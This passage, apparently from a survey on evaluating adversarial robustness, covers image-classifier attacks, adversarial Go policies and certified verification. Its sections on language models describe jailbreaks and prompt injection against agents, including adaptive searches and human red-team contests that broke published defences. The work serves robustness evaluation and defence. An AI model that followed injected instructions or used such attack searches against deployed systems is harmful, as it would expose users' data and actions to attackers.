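Training against small pixel changes gave some protection against the unforeseen attacks, but raising the training budget beyond about 8/255 reduced this protection. A developer who tested only against the usual pixel changes would choose the network trained at 16/255, which is less robust to the unforeseen attacks than the one trained at 4/255.

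In a larger comparison on CIFAR-10, *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, 180 attacks in all. Three types limit the size of the pixel changes in different ways. The other six shift colours, move pixels around, bend the picture, alter its JPEG encoding (two types) or limit how different the result looks according to a measure of visual similarity. None of the 16 networks had been trained on all of these attacks.

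For each attack, the benchmark divides a network's accuracy by that of a small network trained against that attack, and multiplies by 100. The best network's average score over all 180 attacks was 67.76. When Dai and colleagues instead scored each network on the attack where it did worst, the best score was 3.30.

A score of 3.30 means an accuracy of at most 3.3%, whereas guessing among ten classes would give 10%. All 16 networks therefore did worse than guessing on at least one attack. A single very strong attack among the 180 can decide this score. The attack that decided the best general defence's score could be resisted, since the specialist network kept about 30 times that defence's accuracy on it. But the comparison uses a different specialist for each attack, and Tramèr and Boneh's result suggests that one network may be unable to match them all.

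Attacks that move pixels or bend the picture were the hardest to defend against. The best defence averaged 38.48 against elastic distortions. Some methods that improve robustness to small pixel changes were also less useful here. Extra training images raised the average score but hardly changed the worst one, and larger networks often scored lower than smaller ones. Dai and colleagues suggest that larger networks overfit to the kinds of attack they see in training.

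More recent defences have made modest progress. Researchers often report union accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every kind of attack in the test. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which combines several expert networks, raised union accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 15.86% to 18.23%, and on a 100-class version of ImageNet from 37.52% to 39.65%. Its tests used three limits on the size of pixel changes, so these figures do not cover rotation or fog. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reviews larger models, groups of models and other attempts to defend against diverse threats, and concludes that the gains remain limited.

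Another approach is to update a network whenever someone discovers a new attack. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, point out that retraining on the new attack alone weakens protection against the old ones. They derive a limit on how much worse a network can do under one attack than under another:

loss under attack 1 − loss under attack 2 ≤ M · (d₁ + d₂) + D

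Here d₁ and d₂ are the average distances the two attacks can move the network's class scores, M is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with those scores, and D is a sampling error that shrinks as the number of images grows. To keep d₁ and d₂ small, training penalises large movements of the class scores. This improved union accuracy by 5.48% over a sequence of attacks that included pixel changes, moved pixels and shifted colours. The formula is less reassuring about undiscovered attacks, because a developer can reduce d for a known attack but cannot measure it for an unknown one.

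*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) observes that many evaluations still use a single type of attack. Its tests use 21 types, but even a longer list covers only the changes that someone has thought of.

### Changes that alter the right answer

The larger the changes an evaluation allows, the weaker the assumption that the original label is still correct, so allowing larger changes is not necessarily the more cautious choice. If an attack turns a picture of a 3 into a 5, the evaluation counts the correct answer "5" as an error and counts a network that still answers "3" as robust.

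Researchers call the altered picture in the second case an invariance-based adversarial example. Jacobsen and colleagues introduced the idea in 2019, for changes of any size that alter the true class but leave the signals in one of the network's inner layers the same. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, adapted it to the network's final answer and to changes within a budget. If O(x) is the label that people would give, x′ is such an example for a correctly classified image x when

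f(x′) = f(x), O(x′) ≠ O(x) and d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

They also require that people can still assign x′ to some class, which rules out a uniform grey image. Without the budget, an attacker could pick an unaltered 5 that the network mistakes for a 3.

To find such examples on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues took a test image and searched for the most similar training image of another class, after small shifts and rotations. They then moved the test image towards that training image as far as the budget allowed. They also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of those who saw it agreed on a new label.

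| Budget (share of the brightness range) | Successful automated alterations | Successful alterations by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One network had a proof that it would classify at least 87% of the test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated alterations within that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the alterations made by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof is valid, but for many altered images it guarantees a label that people consider wrong.

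The same problem affects the smaller budget of 0.3, at which another MNIST network has a proven accuracy of at least 93.32%. If the 100 images that Tramèr and colleagues altered are typical, at least 14% of test images can be changed within this budget so that people give a different answer but the network provably doesn't.

Adversarial training made this error more common. An undefended network agreed with people on 33% of the successful automated alterations at 0.3, and a network adversarially trained at that budget agreed on none. These percentages come from few images, but networks trained with a range of budgets showed the same trend. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the trend to features that are too robust. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and survives changes of 0.4, but a person would not recognise an 8 by counting bright pixels.

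A better budget cannot fully solve the problem, because distances between pixel values do not match how different the images look to people. Painting over a small object may change the pixels less than harmless noise across the whole picture does. A perfect distance measure would always place images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, so anyone who had one could classify every image correctly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. Tramèr and colleagues therefore conclude that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task.

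### The highest score a classifier should reach

The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is much smaller, but it can also change what people see. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the network that leads the RobustBench list with 73.71% robust accuracy. AutoAttack fooled it on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model, classified the altered versions.

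Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered image as valid if at least two of four people gave it the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong label as the network, often because the picture clearly showed an object of that class. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

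To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, they assumed that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images that the network got right. This gave an average human accuracy of 90.46%, or 96.46% without the invalid images. Removing those images raised the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

The estimate agrees with a prediction the same study made by a different method. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted formulas to the results. According to these formulas, robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, however large the networks and datasets become. Matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations with current methods, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024.

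So a score of 73.71% is better compared with about 90% than with 100%, which makes the gap about 17 points instead of 26. A classifier that agreed with people on all 9,273 remaining images and was marked wrong on every invalid one would score 92.7%. A network could score higher only by giving the original label to images in which people no longer see that class. A score above 92.7% may therefore reflect the same error as the MNIST network's 96%.

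The exact ceiling is uncertain because the estimate relies on three people from the research team, a small and unrepresentative group. They also misclassified some unaltered pictures, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. The ceiling could also be lower than 90%, because AutoAttack searched for changes that fool this network, not people. A search for changes that alter what people see might succeed on many of the other 7,371 images.

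The corrected score of 79.49% may be too high. AutoAttack stops changing an image once it has fooled the network. If the result is invalid, the correction leaves the image out of the test, even though a different change might have fooled the network and left the object recognisable. A fairer correction would run the attack again and accept only valid results, which would require people, or a reliable substitute, to judge the images during the search.

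### A weakness that nobody had tested for

The rules of Go determine which moves are allowed and who has won, so evaluators don't have to guess which changes matter. Even so, a Go program much stronger than professional players had a serious weakness that went unnoticed for years.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself and uses a neural network to look ahead when choosing moves. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but had no access to its parameters or gradients.

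Their first adversary got KataGo to end games too early and won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not look ahead. When they added a rule that prevented this mistake, the adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then trained another adversary against the corrected program, and it exploited a different weakness, a pattern of stones that KataGo misjudges. This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

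The adversary is a weak Go player that amateurs can beat. It beats KataGo only by leading it into positions that KataGo badly misjudges. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the decisive loss. A human expert learned the method from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server.

KataGo's developer then added positions with this pattern to its training. In one test, the new version won all 50 games against the old adversary. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it used a slightly different form of the same pattern to win 47% of 400 games against the new version, which searched 4,096 positions per move.

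In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own continued training on such positions. The second alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness. They trained new adversaries against each defended program.

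| Defended program | Positions examined per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversary that won 91% of its games exploited a completely new weakness, and training it took 6% as much computation as training KataGo. The others used variations of the original pattern that a person can easily handle. The vision transformer result rules out the original network design as the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, since a program that plays only against copies of itself may never learn to punish a mistake they all make.

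The defences did make attacks more difficult. The adversary that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won only 4% when the defended program examined 4,096 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against a fixed adversary takes much less computation than finding a new one. They think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust.

Known attacks are a poor test of a defended system because they are easy to defend against. The program from the nine rounds beat almost every earlier adversary when it could look ahead, so an evaluation that reused those adversaries would have given it an excellent score. Only a new search for attacks on the finished program exposed its remaining weaknesses. KataGo's playing strength and popularity were not reliable signs of robustness either. Enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019 without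 anyone exploiting the weakness, as far as Wang and colleagues know.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but a small study of a very different system had a similar result. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained an adversary against a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Adversarial training reduced successful attacks at the network's weakest point by 96%, from 36,610 to 1,339. A new adversary, trained from scratch against the improved network, then found another weak point, which accounted for most of its successes.

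## Language models, where the possible attacks have no fixed limit

An adversarial example for an image classifier must produce a wrong answer and change the image by no more than ε, and a program can check both conditions. Neither condition carries over to language models, which read a piece of text (the prompt) and write a reply. A reply has no single right answer to compare it with, and there is no agreed limit on the prompt.

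Evaluators mostly test language models against two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get the model to produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that the model reads while working for someone else. Injections are most dangerous with agents, models that can act through tools, because one that follows a hidden instruction may delete files or send private data to a stranger.

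### Why there is no agreed budget

Researchers limit how much an attacker may change an image so that the correct answer stays the same. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper on attacks against language models, that this reason for a limit does not apply to jailbreaks, because a harmful reply is a failure whatever the prompt was. Researchers therefore usually allow any text. Successful attacks have used role play, social engineering, very long inputs, conversations that build up over many turns, and strings of characters that are meaningless to people. No single measure of distance covers all of these. Some researchers also let the attacker retrain the model or remove some of its parameters.

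Some prompts that produce forbidden text should not count as attacks. If a user supplies a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it, the user learns nothing new. Rando and colleagues point out that no common standard exists for such cases, so two evaluators can report different success rates for the same replies.

Searching for attacks is also harder. Text consists of tokens (words or parts of words), and nothing lies halfway between two tokens, so an attack cannot take small steps along the gradient as PGD does. GCG, a well-known method, uses the gradient to suggest replacement tokens and then tests them. According to *The Attacker Moves Second*, GCG makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 queries, to optimise 20 tokens. An attack also needs a substitute for its real goal, because no formula defines a harmful reply. A common choice is the probability that the reply begins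 by agreeing to help, but a reply can begin that way and still be harmless.

Results are also hard to reproduce. Companies update their models without saying so, and their products may include filters that outsiders cannot see, so researchers who repeat an attack a month later may be testing a different system.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Developers often tested defences for language models on a fixed list of known attacks. In October 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues published *The Attacker Moves Second*, which tested twelve such defences with attacks that adapt to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

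All the attacks repeat the same loop. They propose some text, score the result, keep the most promising candidates and use them to propose better ones. The team used four versions:

- A gradient attack, which they tried on only one defence because they consider such attacks unreliable for text.
- Reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model makes five attempts per session, sees the reply and a score after each, and has its parameters updated across sessions.
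- An evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites earlier candidates, for up to 800 queries per task.
- A public contest for people.

The search needs a second model to rate each attempt from 1 to 10, because a result of only "succeeded" or "failed" would not distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Image attacks use a loss function for the same reason.

| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
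|---|---|---|
| Added instructions (3 defences) | Reminds the model of its task or marks which text to trust | 95–99% |
| Training (3) | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96–100% |
| Filters (4) | A separate model screens the text | 71–94% |
| Hidden checks (2) | Tests for tampering in a way the attacker is not supposed to know | 89–95% for one; the other failed every time |

These figures come from different test suites and models, so they can't be used to rank the defences. For eight of the twelve, the search attack ran on 80 tasks from AgentDojo, a simulated office in which an agent handles messages, calendars and bookings. Results there depended heavily on which model the defence protected. The table compares AgentDojo's standard fixed attack with the search attack.

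| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A developer who tested any of these defences on that model with the fixed attack would have measured perfect robustness and might have credited the defence.

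Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences based on added instructions offer no improvement over an undefended model. The results for Gemini fit that conclusion, but Spotlighting, one of these defences, lowered the search's success on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. The drop may reflect real protection or a search that stopped too early. The team ran the search once per task, reports that results vary a lot between runs, and expects a larger search budget to break GPT-5 Mini as well. PIGuard reduced the search's success on both models, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

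The study left out defences that make an agent plan all its actions before it reads any untrusted text. The attacks would have failed against these defences on most of the chosen tasks, because hidden instructions cannot change a plan that already exists. Such defences suit only some tasks, but because the study did not test them, the twelve failures do not show that every kind of defence fails.

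### What people found that the search missed

More than 500 people entered the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges. They could watch the agent's actions after each attempt and revise their text, but did not know which defences they might be facing. Each challenge was beaten by at least one person.

People collectively succeeded on all 29 challenges that overlapped with the automated tests, and the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each challenge and the search had one run. Only three people attempted all 29. One did better than the search, succeeding on 75%, and the other two did worse. The contest therefore shows that the search missed attacks that exist, but not that a typical person is better at finding them.

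Programs such as PGD are better than people at attacking image classifiers. Here, though, an evaluator who relied on automated search alone would have recorded nearly a third of these challenges as withstood, even though all of them had been successfully attacked.

### When the attacker can learn from failures

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured how much an attacker gains from further attempts. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios, such as a coding assistant that must not reveal a password or a reviewer that must not accept a weak paper. In each contest, one language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds. The attacker sees all its earlier attempts and the replies, but the defender has no memory of earlier rounds. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles. Each of the nine pairings of attacker and defender was run five times in every scenario,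 for a total of 945 contests.

| Rounds counted | Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

Stopping the evaluation after one attempt would have made these models look almost perfectly robust. The attackers' success rate was still rising when the contests ended, so they had not found every attack they could in 15 rounds.

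In a separate test on three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while those that could not won none. Both had 15 attempts, so extra tries alone do not explain the increase. In another test, an attacker won 57% of contests against defenders that started afresh and 31% against defenders that remembered the conversation. When Jain and colleagues also told the attacker that the defender would remember, the attacker won 15%.

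The choice of attacker also made a large difference. Opus won 53 of its 315 contests as attacker and GPT-5.4 won 17. Jain and colleagues note that an attacking model may refuse to write certain attacks, a cause of failure that does not arise with PGD. They report that three attackers together, in three times as many contests, found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone. But they treat inputs as distinct unless the text is identical, so every success counted as distinct. The gain is smaller when counted by scenario. The three attackers together broke seven scenarios against Opus, nine against GPT-5.4 and twelve against Gemini, while the Opus attacker alone broke seven, eight and nine.

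### From one attempt to many

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attack attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. A success rate that looks negligible for one attempt can therefore be serious for an agent that reads thousands of emails.

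But attempts are rarely independent, and the true figure can be higher or lower than this one. With 100 tasks, an average of 1% of attempts might succeed because every attempt works on one task and none works on the other 99. The attacker then succeeds on 1% of tasks after one attempt and still 1% after 100. The average is also 1% if the attacker has 100 different ideas for each task, exactly one of which works, and tries them in random order without repeating any, but the attacker then succeeds on every task within 100 attempts. So an average of 1% per attempt is compatible with a success rate anywhere from 1% to 100% after 100 attempts.

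The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong prompt injections against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% within ten and 99% within 100. The shortfall suggests that some tasks were much harder to attack than others, so repeated attempts on the hard ones added little.

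In Jain and colleagues' contests, the attackers' success rate reached 11.4% after 15 rounds. If the rounds had been independent, the first-round rate of 3 in 945 would have led to 4.7%. Three successes are too few for a precise prediction, but the later rounds also suggest that the rounds were not independent. The success rate per round rose from 0.3% in the first to about 1.7% in the second and third, as the attackers learned from the replies. It then fell to about 0.5% in the last five rounds, presumably because the contests still running were the hardest to win.

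An evaluator can't work out an attack's success rate over many attempts from its success rate on one, so reports need to give both. System cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model's tests, differ widely in what they report. In a comparison of cards from spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported prompt injection results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one test and for 1 and 200 on others. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score on known attacks, and Google published no prompt injection test for Gemini 3.

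The reported success rates also vary with the model's task. VentureBeat reports that injections against Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, they succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With additional safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%.

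OpenAI's later figures for GPT-5.6 are average attack success rates per attempt. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives 3.77% for indirect prompt injections against the version called Sol and adds that this is not the probability of a breach in real use. This average is compatible with a success rate anywhere from 3.77% to 100% after 100 attempts.

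Newer models do better on the same tests. Anthropic reports that in one injection test without safeguards, the attack success rate fell from 31.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for Opus 5, which came out in July 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and that the success rate within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test fell from 5.5% to 2.0%. This is real progress against the attacks in those tests, and it is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Rando and colleagues, who fear another decade without meaningful progress.

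Even with no successful attacks in the 129 scenarios, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level, if those scenarios were a random sample of the ones the model will face. Another assistant withstood 6,000 attempts, which would put the limit at 0.05% per attempt. But Willison (2026) warns that those failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail. Both limits assume that future attacks will resemble past ones, and an adaptive attacker will try to find different ones.

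### Errors by the judge

Evaluators usually use another language model, or a program that looks for particular words, to decide whether each reply counts as a successful attack. Rando and colleagues describe three problems with using a model as the judge. The judge may count any reply that is not a refusal as harmful. An attack can fool the judge as well as the model under test. And if a defence uses a filter similar to the judge, the two will miss the same harmful replies, so the defence will score better than it should.

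Let r be the true success rate, s the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and q the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Then

reported rate = s · r + q · (1 − r).

Suppose the judge recognises 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes. If the true success rate is 50%, the measured rate will be 45.5%, which is a modest error. If the true rate is 0.1%, the measured rate will be about 1.1%, eleven times too high. False alarms therefore distort the measured rate most when the model is robust. They also accumulate over repeated attempts. At the same 1% error rate, with independent errors, a model that resists every attack will seem to have been broken within 100 attempts on 63% of tasks.

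For image classifiers, measured robust accuracy can never be lower than the true value, because anyone can verify that an attack succeeded. A judge that sometimes counts failed attacks as successes removes this guarantee, so measured robustness can also be too low. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand. These checks matter because an attack guided by the judge's score tends to find the judge's mistakes. In one case, the attacking model learned to repeat a phrase many times, which raised its score without revealing a weakness in the defence.

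Jain and colleagues used fixed checks, and the number of successes they counted depended on which check they used. Their main check found 108 successes in the 945 contests. A broader one, which searched the whole reply for forbidden text, found 152. In a scenario about confidential assessments of suppliers, the count rose from 0 to 24 out of 45. Some of the extra cases are not leaks, because the replies only repeated text the attacker had supplied.

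In their public competition on a smaller model, the recorded success rate was 23.2%. It fell to 19.6% when they left out contests in which the defender's software had failed, and to 14.4% under stricter checks, although the attacks and replies were the same.

The measured success rate of attacks depends on how success is defined, even if the judge makes no mistakes. In a contest Gray Swan ran in 2026, an injection counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts, and about 3% succeeded. The rate would have been the same or higher if every harmful action had counted, whether or not the agent hid it.

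### Reporting what an attack costs

A 95% success rate may be a poor guide to ordinary use if reaching it took an expert team with unlimited computing power. Few real attackers have such resources, and those who do may not find the target worth the expense. Nasr and colleagues deliberately disregarded the resources an attack needs, because they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. In their view, a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary processors is not secure in the way good encryption is.

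Reporting the success rate together with the effort behind it would address both concerns. A curve of success rate against the number of queries would show the effect of effort, just as a robustness curve shows the effect of ε. On AgentDojo, the search needed a median of 13 queries to find its first success against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14 with Spotlighting, 21 with PromptGuard and 46 with PIGuard. Spotlighting therefore barely increased the effort needed to attack Gemini, while PIGuard more than tripled it. These medians exclude tasks on which the search failed, so they understate the effort needed against PIGuard, where the search failed on 29% of tasks.

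The number of queries is an imperfect measure of an attacker's effort, because a person writes far fewer prompts than a program but spends more time on each. In Jain and colleagues' records, dividing the totals for all 945 contests by the 108 successes gives roughly 122 rounds, an hour of running time and a million tokens per success. With GPT-5.4 as the only attacker, each success would have taken about twice as many contests.

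Reusing an attack can also take less effort than finding it. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful sequences of prompts unchanged. The sequences worked again on the same model in 67% of trials and on a different model in 12%, although those found against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini 72% of the time. A search that isn't worth the effort for a single victim can be worthwhile for an attacker who can reuse the prompt on thousands of people.

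## What proofs of robustness can and cannot show

However long an attack runs, its failures only put an upper limit on a model's robustness. A certificate supplies the lower limit. To produce one, a verifier treats all the allowed changes to an input together and tries to prove that none of them alters the model's answer. With S(xᵢ) again standing for the allowed versions of image xᵢ,

certified accuracy = (number of i for which the verifier proves f(x′) = yᵢ for every x′ in S(xᵢ)) / N.

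If the verifier makes no mistakes, every image it certifies also counts towards true robust accuracy, so

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both a lower and an upper bound on the robust accuracy of its networks, using AutoAttack for the upper bound. If the lower bound ever exceeded the upper bound, the attack or the verifier would have to contain an error.

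*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls a verifier sound if it never certifies an input that has an adversarial example, and complete if it certifies every robust input. The bracket requires only soundness, so a sound but incomplete verifier still gives a valid lower limit, though that limit may be far too low.

### Bound propagation

Bound propagation starts with the range of values each pixel may take and calculates, layer by layer, the range of every number inside the network. The lowest value of a weighted sum is found by using the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight. For example, if x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1, then 2x₁ − 3x₂ lies between −3 and 2. Many networks then apply a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, which changes this range to 0 to 2. If the lowest possible score for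 the right class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no allowed change to the pixels can alter the network's answer.

This takes little more computation than running the network, but the ranges can be much too wide. Consider a tiny network that computes

0.1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

and gives the right answer whenever the result is positive. The result is always 0.1, so the network is perfectly robust. Now let x vary between −0.5 and 0.5. Each ReLU then lies between 0 and 0.5, and simple interval bounds put the result between 0.1 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.4 and 0.1 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.6. The lower bound is negative, so the proof fails. It fails because interval arithmetic does not record that both terms depend on the same x, and so it allows for the first to be 0 while the second is 0.5.

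Better verifiers bound each ReLU with straight lines that depend on x. In this range, ReLU(x) is never below 0.5x and never above 0.5x + 0.25. When the verifier subtracts the upper line from the lower one, x cancels and the bound on the result improves to 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15, which is still negative. The verifier can then split the problem at x = 0 and bound each side separately. Both ReLUs equal 0 when x is negative and x when it is positive, so the result is exactly 0.1 on each side, which completes the proof. This procedure is called "branch and bound".

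A proof of robustness can fail because its bounds are loose, even when no adversarial example exists. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) measured how loose the bounds can be on small MNIST networks. When the change to each pixel was limited, the best certified distance was less than half the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. At that ratio, a network that withstands changes of 0.1 would be certified only for changes of less than 0.05.

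### Attacks compared with exact verification

Tjeng and colleagues built a complete verifier. They wrote the whole network as a set of linear constraints plus one yes-or-no variable for each ReLU whose state is uncertain. If a ReLU's input x lies between l (negative) and u (positive), its output y must satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l·(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1.

Setting a to 0 forces y to be 0, and setting a to 1 forces y to equal x. Standard optimisation software then searches for an allowed input that gives a wrong class the highest score. With enough time, it either finds one, which is an adversarial example, or proves that none exists.

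Running this on all 10,000 MNIST test images gave the exact robust accuracy of several networks, so attack results could be compared with the true figure, which is usually unknown. The table shows four networks with the same design, each trained for the budget in its row. The certified figures come from an earlier, incomplete method.

| Budget | Certified earlier | Exact | Measured with PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
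| 0.1 | 94.18% | 95.62% | 95.89% |
| 0.2 | 82.50% | 89.32% | 90.46% |
| 0.3 | 64.97% | 74.21% | 77.30% |
| 0.4 | 37.51% | 51.02% | 60.78% |

PGD's estimate of robust accuracy was almost exactly right at a perturbation budget of 0.1 and nearly ten points too high at 0.4. The incomplete proofs gave estimates that were too low, and their error was larger than PGD's at every budget.

The same results show what share of the existing adversarial examples PGD finds. An evaluator can normally only estimate this share by planting some adversarial examples. Of the images that each network classified correctly and that had an adversarial example, PGD found one for about 89% at 0.1 and about 57% at 0.4. At 0.4, roughly one in six of the images that survived PGD had an adversarial example that it missed.

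PGD mostly missed examples that lay close to the edge of the budget. Tjeng and colleagues suggest that such examples occupy less of the allowed region, so a random starting point is less likely to lead to one. Their analysis used a single start per image. More starts or a series of attacks such as AutoAttack would probably have missed fewer, so the ten-point gap reflects one weak search more than the typical error of a modern evaluation. Tjeng and colleagues also point out that someone could exploit this weakness by training a network to have as many adversarial examples as possible just inside the budget.

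### What makes a network hard to verify

The computation needed for verification depends less on the total number of ReLUs than on the number of unstable ones, whose input can be either positive or negative within the perturbation budget. If a ReLU's input always has the same sign, the verifier can replace the ReLU with a simple formula. Each unstable ReLU may double the number of cases, so 30 of them can produce about a billion. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the computational complexity of Tjeng and colleagues' method as exponential in the number of unstable ReLUs.

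Two of the MNIST networks had the same design, with 4,804 ReLUs. One was trained in a way that makes proofs easier. On average, 121 of its ReLUs were unstable and verification took 3.5 seconds per image. The other, which went through ordinary adversarial training, had 546 unstable ReLUs and took 136 seconds per image, and 3% of the images were still undecided after 20 minutes each.

A developer can raise certified accuracy without making a network more robust. Tjeng and colleagues could establish only that the robust accuracy of a network with 500 ReLUs was between 69.19% and 85.64%. They then set the smallest 80% of the weights in its first layer and the smallest 25% in its second to zero, and the range narrowed to between 81.74% and 84.97%. The lower end, which is the certified accuracy, rose by more than 12 points, while the upper end fell slightly and clean accuracy hardly changed. Most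 of the apparent gain came from the network becoming easier to analyse.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect verification to be difficult. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a given condition is NP-complete. A proposed violation is easy to check, but no known method can efficiently find one in every network that has one. Such a method would also efficiently solve every other problem in the large class called NP.

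The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A solution to the puzzle must make every clause true, where a clause might be "A or not B or C". Let a, b and c be inputs between 0 and 1, and let t = a + (1 − b) + c. If the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − t) is 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. To enforce exact values, the network also computes ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1), which is zero only when a is 0 or 1, and does the same for the other inputs. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes every clause's output 1 and all of these extra outputs 0.

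NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many real cases are easier. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four verifiers solved all 100 networks built from such puzzles, with up to 100 variables each.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing makes a new classifier, g, from any classifier f without analysing the network (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). The new classifier adds random noise to many copies of the image and returns the class that f gives most often. The noise on each colour value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

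Suppose f returns the most common class A with probability p_A, and the runner-up with probability p_B. Then g returns A for every change whose Euclidean length is less than

R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ].
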